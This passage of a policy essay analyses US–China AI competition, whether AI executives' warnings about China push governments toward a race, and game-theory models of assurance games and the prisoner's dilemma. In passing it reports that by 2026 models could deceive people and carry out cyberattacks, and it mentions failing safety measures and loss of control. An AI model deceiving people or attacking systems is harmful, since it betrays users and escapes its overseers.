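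By then Trump and Amodei both accepted precautions that would not let China get ahead. Amodei thought America could require testing and waits of two or three months without letting that happen, but Trump did not. The White House had already accepted the part of Amodei's plan that would slow development the least. Amodei noted in his second essay that the White House's agreement with the industry that autumn called for steps similar to embedded evaluators.

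Mark Zuckerberg's August essay came a month after Meta's chief AI scientist signed the employees' letter and before Amodei's first essay. Zuckerberg called for speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. He partly agrees with Amodei on this, but they disagree about what to do with the resulting lead. Zuckerberg's commercial interest is unclear because Meta had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. A slowdown by the leading companies could have helped Meta catch up, while a limit on the whole industry could have kept it behind.

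Axios reports that David Sacks, who still advises Trump and had already warned about losing the lead to China, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules or regulators meant to restrain it.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic response to the November proposals outside Anthropic. The idea had more support in September, when it was still general and nobody had proposed a number of days.

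### Whether officials still need the companies

Johnson, Bessent and Trump kept citing China after the heads of several leading AI companies asked for a slowdown. This is evidence that their belief about China no longer depends on those companies, and Bessent's earlier statements show that he held it before the request.

But other companies were still telling officials to hurry. Zuckerberg wanted acceleration, and the super PAC Leading the Future was spending against politicians who wanted stricter rules. So an official who ignored Amodei in September could still have been listening to industry. The companies calling for a slowdown also hadn't told officials that they were wrong about China. In the week of his essay, Amodei told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026).

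Executives can change their advice on their own, but they need the government's help to slow the industry down. Competitors that agree to limit what they develop may break antitrust law, which exists partly to stop companies from restricting output together. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment notes that some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop an agreement. An official who believes a slowdown would help China could therefore prevent one even if every leading American company wanted it.

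Trump's milder statements in November don't show that Amodei or the companies had changed his mind, because the midterm elections gave him a reason to sound more careful. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January, and Stanton reports the view that voters had sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI".

Describing China as an enemy may also make it harder to win support for cooperation later. A freelance policy adviser makes this point in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), citing a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The study looked at ordinary people rather than leaders, but it suggests that a company's earlier warnings could still have an effect after the company changes its policy advice.

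### Whether the slowdown is a bid for advantage

Sacks and some Chinese experts dislike the plan for opposite reasons, but both are suspicious about who would benefit. Xiao Qian, of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. According to Stan, Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei openly sought to widen the American lead.

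American critics have noticed Anthropic's position too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so, and Parekh reports that its share price was up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the second essay. Investors apparently didn't expect the voluntary limits to hurt the company much, though a rise on one morning can have other causes.

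Altman and Musk welcomed the idea of a slowdown, which is odd if Anthropic's main aim was to beat OpenAI and xAI. They may have hoped that the leader would slow down and let them catch up. Their agreement does not refute Sacks, because all three companies could still gain at the expense of Chinese labs, anyone who gives models away, and start-ups that would struggle to pay for audits.

The details of the November plan fit his accusation less well. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from liability. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely want a single federal rule and protection from lawsuits, as OpenAI did in March 2025. The proposed wait would also apply first to whichever company had just built a much stronger model,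 and Amodei evidently expects that company to sometimes be Anthropic.

Anthropic's voluntary wait is weaker evidence, since 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to require. The six-week delay in training is probably a bigger sacrifice. The chip controls do Anthropic little or no harm and hurt its Chinese competitors, so the accusation of self-interest is most convincing there, although Amodei had supported such controls for two years before he asked for a slowdown.

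### Whether executives learned something new

Others can partly check Amodei's explanation for changing his mind. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how more capable ones might go wrong. By 2026 models could act on their own, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so extra time would be more useful. Leicht gives a similar explanation, that models were helping researchers build better models while safety measures kept failing.

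The timing broadly supports this. Amodei signed the employees' letter in July, so his interest in slowing down predates the public alarm of September. But public pressure may have affected when he wrote his essay. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and his post had more than 170 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Amodei's essay appeared four days after the resignation.

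Executives can be frightened by what they learn and still look for the response that suits their company. Amodei's proposals on testing and liability seem to reflect fear of the technology more than commercial interest, while his proposals on chips both address that fear and help Anthropic's sales.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Records of officials' conversations would help show whether officials still take their view of China from companies. Reporters found out who called Trump before he postponed his order in May, but not whether the callers mentioned China. If Meta and the big investors also supported a slowdown and the White House still refused, the refusal would be much harder to attribute to industry.

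Anthropic's motives would become clearer if a rival passed it, because a company that mainly feared the technology would keep to its own wait, while one that mainly wanted to protect its lead would be tempted to shorten it. If Beijing offered to slow down in exchange for chips, with inspections that worked, and Anthropic refused even to consider the offer, the company's Chinese critics would have a stronger case.

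To find out whether executives learned something new, investigators could compare companies' internal risk assessments from before and after the summer of 2026. They could also look at what Chinese developers conclude from their own models, since those developers gain nothing from an American lead. Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, thinks Beijing may change its position on slowing down as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in the systems they build.

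## Whether a commercial rivalry has become a security dilemma between states

Singer hopes that Chinese companies will discover for themselves how dangerous advanced AI can be. But Washington and Beijing could both fear the technology and still race because each expected the other to. Jervis began his 1978 article with a similar predicament, Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. So a hunter who doubts his companions will chase a rabbit too, although he would prefer the stag. This is an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate but will stop if he expects the others to.

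Not all rivalries are like this. The political scientist Shiping Tang set out a strict version of the security dilemma in 2009 and applied it the next year in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict* (2010). Together, Jervis and Tang suggest five tests:

1. No authority stands above the two states.
2. Both have mainly defensive aims.
3. Neither can be sure of the other's intentions.
4. What each does for its own safety makes the other less safe.
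5. Each answers the other's measures with more of its own.

### Applying the tests

America and China meet the test about authority, since no court can enforce a promise between them. Jervis adds that governments can't bind their successors, or even themselves. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and had reversed the decision by that summer.

The United States and China also meet the uncertainty test for a security dilemma, and AI adds to the uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is stronger. They may not even agree on what they are competing for. According to CFR's *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Americans tend to define the contest as a race to AGI, and who is ahead may depend on the definition.

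Aims are much harder to judge. Tang distinguishes motives, which are a state's goals, from intentions, which are the means it prefers. All states want power, he argues, but malign ones seek it by deliberately threatening others, and a true security dilemma exists only when neither state does this. Relations between Washington and Moscow got steadily worse from about 1944 to 1948, but Tang considers this early Cold War period a spiral of hostility and not a security dilemma, because in his view Stalin's Soviet Union was malign.

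China's goal of leading in AI by 2030 and America's goal of "global AI dominance" both prove little by Tang's standard. The evidence about means is mixed. China's plans focus on economic applications, but Xi has also called for intelligent weapons, and Beijing has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force. A Chinese official could fairly call Amodei's entente strategy a threat, although Amodei does not speak for Washington. It is unknown whether both countries' aims in AI are mainly defensive, and under Tang's definition their rivalry cannot be called a security dilemma until that is settled. Jervis is less strict. He applied the idea to Britain and Germany before 1914 even though he thought the German navy was aimed at Britain.

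The rivalry partly meets the test about measures that make the other side less safe. Chip controls do weaken China, but they fit the theory awkwardly because Jervis was mostly interested in harm that states do inadvertently, as Britain did with its fleet. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls primarily target advanced AI rather than the semiconductors it needs. An American official may regard this as self-defence, but Washington means to slow Chinese AI, and China's limits on rare earths are just as deliberate.

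The companies' own products more closely resemble Jervis's fleet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build data centres and train better models largely to win customers from one another. Some of those models can also break into foreign computers, so Beijing may see a commercial advance as an increase in American power. This link between commercial advances and American power does not depend on lobbying, and would remain even if every American executive stopped mentioning China.

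It is unclear how much safety either country has lost. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares today's export controls with those of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept technology from the Soviet bloc. It finds that Chinese companies are obtaining banned technology and innovating with it. If so, the controls have harmed China less, and protected the United States less, than Beijing's protests suggest.

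The two countries also partly meet the test of a spiral of responses. In Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, the Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a "snowball effect" in which Washington takes stronger measures against Chinese AI and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly including the Taiwan Strait. Rhodium also observes that no competitor has a clear idea of what winning would look like. Without one, they do not know when to stop, so a spiral is harder to end.

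Taiwan matters because its company TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. According to an essay in The Cairo Review, if Beijing believed that American companies were nearing AGI with those chips, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not. The essay focuses less on which country is actually ahead than on the danger of one believing that the other is.

The record so far supports only part of Rhodium's account. China did look for leverage, and found it in gallium, germanium and rare earths. But the escalation has not been continuous. In October 2025 both governments suspended some of their measures in the same deal. Washington issued its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, and China promised countermeasures the next day, but Trump and Xi still discussed AI safety when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

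Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy for Biden's National Security Council, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the United States has escalation dominance in a trade war, meaning that it can raise the stakes further than China can. If he is right, the spiral should end with Beijing backing down. He stresses the American rule on affiliates of listed companies, but Washington suspended that rule in the October 2025 deal, so neither side seems to have dominated.

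### A model of the race

The tests don't show how a company's warning could turn caution into a race. A small model can, though the numbers here are only an illustration and nobody has measured them. Suppose that America and China each choose between racing to superintelligence and restraint. In each box, America's payoff comes first:

| | China shows restraint | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America shows restraint** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
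| **America races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country does better if both hold back than if it races alone, because the winner may lose control of what it builds. Its worst outcome is to hold back while the other races, because the other country then gets superintelligence first and may use it to dictate terms.

Let *p* be the chance, in Washington's opinion, that China will race. On average, America then gets:

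- from restraint, 4 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 4 − 4*p*
- from racing, 3 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 3 − *p*

Racing is better once *p* passes one third. So Washington might race even if it thought that China probably wouldn't.

Two other papers assign similar payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives mutual restraint 5, racing alone 3 and restraint alone 0. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives mutual restraint 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and restraint alone 0. With the second set of payoffs, racing is the better choice only if *p*, the probability that the rival races, exceeds eight ninths. All three versions are assurance games, but this threshold varies greatly between them because it depends on invented payoffs.

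The result also depends on how much a country loses by holding back alone. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead on that weapon. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Jervis uses the dispute to show that a country with a margin of safety can wait and see what its rival does. If America's lead in AI raised its payoff for restraint alone from 0 to 1, racing would have the higher expected payoff only if *p* were above one half.

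Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner could dominate the world and trusts its own safety measures. The expected value of racing is then 5 − 3*p*, which is greater than the 4 − 4*p* expected from restraint, whatever *p* is. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. America would race even if it were certain that China would not, so lobbying about China's intentions would not change Washington's decision.

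### Adding the companies' warnings

In the assurance game, warnings can matter a great deal. Suppose that Washington starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that China is bent on racing. That is below one third, so it shows restraint. American companies know whether the threat is real, and they always warn when it is. The value of a warning depends on how often they also warn when the threat is not real:

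| How often companies warn when the threat is not real | Washington's belief after a warning | America's better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.2 | Restraint |
| Half the time | One third | Neither is better |
| A quarter of the time | 0.5 | Racing |

In 100 such situations, the threat would be real in 20, and the companies would warn in all 20. If they also warned in a quarter of the other 80, they would raise 20 false alarms. Half of the 40 warnings would then be true, so a warning would raise the belief that the threat is real from 0.2 to 0.5.

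Careful officials would therefore ignore a company that always brings up China and listen to one that does so more selectively. In the model, threat inflation does harm when officials overestimate how selective a company is. If companies always warn, but officials think they raise false alarms in only a quarter of the cases where there is no threat, officials will put the probability of a threat at 0.5 when the evidence supports 0.2. They will then race when restraint was the better choice.

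The model's assumption that the companies know what China will do is generous to them. The model also shows why a warning may have no effect on an official who already agrees with it, such as a president who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China will race and so needs no persuading.

Once America races, for whatever reason, China's choice changes. It would now get 0 from restraint and 2 from racing, so it races. Each country gets 2 when it could have had 4. The company can point out that China is racing, just as it predicted, and nobody can now tell whether China would have raced anyway.

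Officials who consider how Beijing will react should want stronger evidence that China is bent on racing before they start racing themselves. Suppose that China will race if America does, and otherwise only if it was already bent on doing so. America then gets 2 for certain by racing, because it can no longer race alone and get 3. Restraint is still worth 4 − 4*p*, so racing is better only if *p* is above one half.

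Officials may never consider mutual restraint. Jervis cites a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway toward the Persian–Afghan border. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and it favored building. It never mentioned the possibility that both would leave the border alone. American arguments about AI often omit the same possibility. For example, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September 2026 that America would lose its edge under a moratorium, which assumes that China would carry on.

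### Models with more of the world in them

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more detailed model of two states that either pause or race. A racing state accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains, how costly losing control would be, and how sure anyone can be that superintelligence is possible. Four situations can result:

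- Both states pause, because each fears catastrophe too much to race even if the other does.
- Both race, because each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe.
- They are in an assurance game, and trust decides whether they pause or race.
- The leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

A mutual race is most likely when the two states are nearly level, since either might win by cutting corners. That gives some support to Amodei's idea that a longer lead would let America be more careful. But American opponents of a slowdown fear a situation in which only the leader pauses. Chip controls could help America out of a close race, but China might still not slow down with it.

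Roussel and colleagues think that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in both countries' interest, though they acknowledge that the conditions for one currently look limited. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect to be worse off once they count the cost of a global disaster, because coming second would be worse still. The paper predicts that voluntary pauses will fail in this region because a promise to pause doesn't change what either side stands to gain or lose.

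The kind of agreement that could work therefore depends on which game the states are in. In an assurance game, neither side wants to cheat if the other complies, so each government mainly needs to see that the other is complying. Katzke and Futerman argue that even far from perfect inspections could be good enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government gains by cheating even when it fully trusts the other side to comply, so an agreement also needs penalties large enough to remove the temptation.

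Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating would also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to monitor than most AI, because building it would require enormous data centres that outsiders could see. They concede that monitoring would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites.

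### Whether the conflict would exist without the companies

Rendall and colleagues believe that the United States could provoke a race China has not yet joined. They don't see the secrecy and tight technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and in public China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first. They also doubt that Washington is racing consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. But they think China may feel compelled to race if the American story about a race becomes widely accepted.

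They warn that China might win such a race, that it might lead to war, or that people might lose control of AI altogether. On war, they worry that countries would hand more military decisions to machines, and that one country might attack rather than let the other gain a decisive lead. But they also say that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over its data centres unless the danger seemed immediate.

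One proposal is for the United States to share with China what American researchers learn about controlling AI, even without an agreement. The United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The comparison is good for methods that only make AI safer, but weaker for methods that would also make a rival's models more useful.

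The claim that China has not joined the race is weaker now that the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want AGI or superintelligence. Leonard Dung is an author of this paper as well as *Against racing to AGI* and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, so their agreement should not count as three separate judgments.

Others think the conflict between the states is real and would exist without the companies. Rendall and colleagues quote the political scientist Graham Allison, who puts AI at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen". A Thucydidean rivalry is one between an established power and a rising one. Rosato would expect great powers to compete under almost any circumstances. The history supports this view, since China set up its main chip fund in 2014, Washington restricted chip sales before ChatGPT came out, and the dispute over Taiwan is older than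 any AI company.

This is good evidence that the companies did not create the rivalry, but they may still have affected how dangerous it became. Jervis describes how Britain and France responded differently to Germany between the world wars. France saw a greater threat and kept a larger army, while Britain hoped that conciliation would work. France may have made the hostility of the 1920s worse, and Britain misjudged Hitler in the 1930s. If different beliefs can lead two countries to respond so differently to the same enemy, companies that change American beliefs about China could affect the rivalry too.

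*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) reports on a war game about AI that its authors had run for years. In the game, countries that fell behind often started a conflict to stop the leader from locking in its power and values, and this could ruin even very good safety work. Players generally portrayed AI companies as less responsible than either the American or the Chinese government. War games only show what players imagine governments would do.

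### Which facts fit which game

| Fact | The game it fits best | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments suspended export measures in the same deal in October 2025 | Assurance game | States may also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect to play it many times |
| China's plans favor applying AI, and it has no known state project to build superintelligence | Assurance game, with China showing restraint | China may be holding back only because it lacks chips |
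| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" | Either | Holding back alone is the worst result in both games |
| Trump's policy is "global AI dominance", and Amodei once hoped for an "eternal 1991" | Prisoner's dilemma | Trump has since agreed to talks with Xi, and Amodei wants coordination on safety |
| Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, and Beijing held up large imports | Neither | One government may have wanted revenue and the other a market for its own chipmakers |

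Players fear losing in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, so officials' warnings about a Chinese lead don't show which game they think they are playing. Their statements about winning are more useful. A government is in an assurance game if it would give up the chance to win in return for verified Chinese restraint, and in a prisoner's dilemma if it would still want to win. Neither the United States nor China has had to make this choice, because neither has publicly offered the other such a deal.

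The two countries' interests may also conflict on some subjects and overlap on others. America wants to keep an advantage in chips that China wants to remove, and better information about each other's intentions would not end that disagreement. But neither country gains if the other loses control of an AI system and has a disaster. If the subjects do differ in this way, companies' warnings about China could do the most harm on loss of control, because an agreement to prevent it depends on what each government expects of the other.

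Jervis recommends breaking a large bargain into small ones, so that a partner who cheats gains little and the other side finds out early. The channel for reporting AI incidents that Trump and Xi had agreed to set up at their Washington meeting in September 2026 is a bargain of about that size. If China failed to report an incident and Washington found out, the United States would have lost little by trusting China and would have gained information about Beijing that no American company could have provided.
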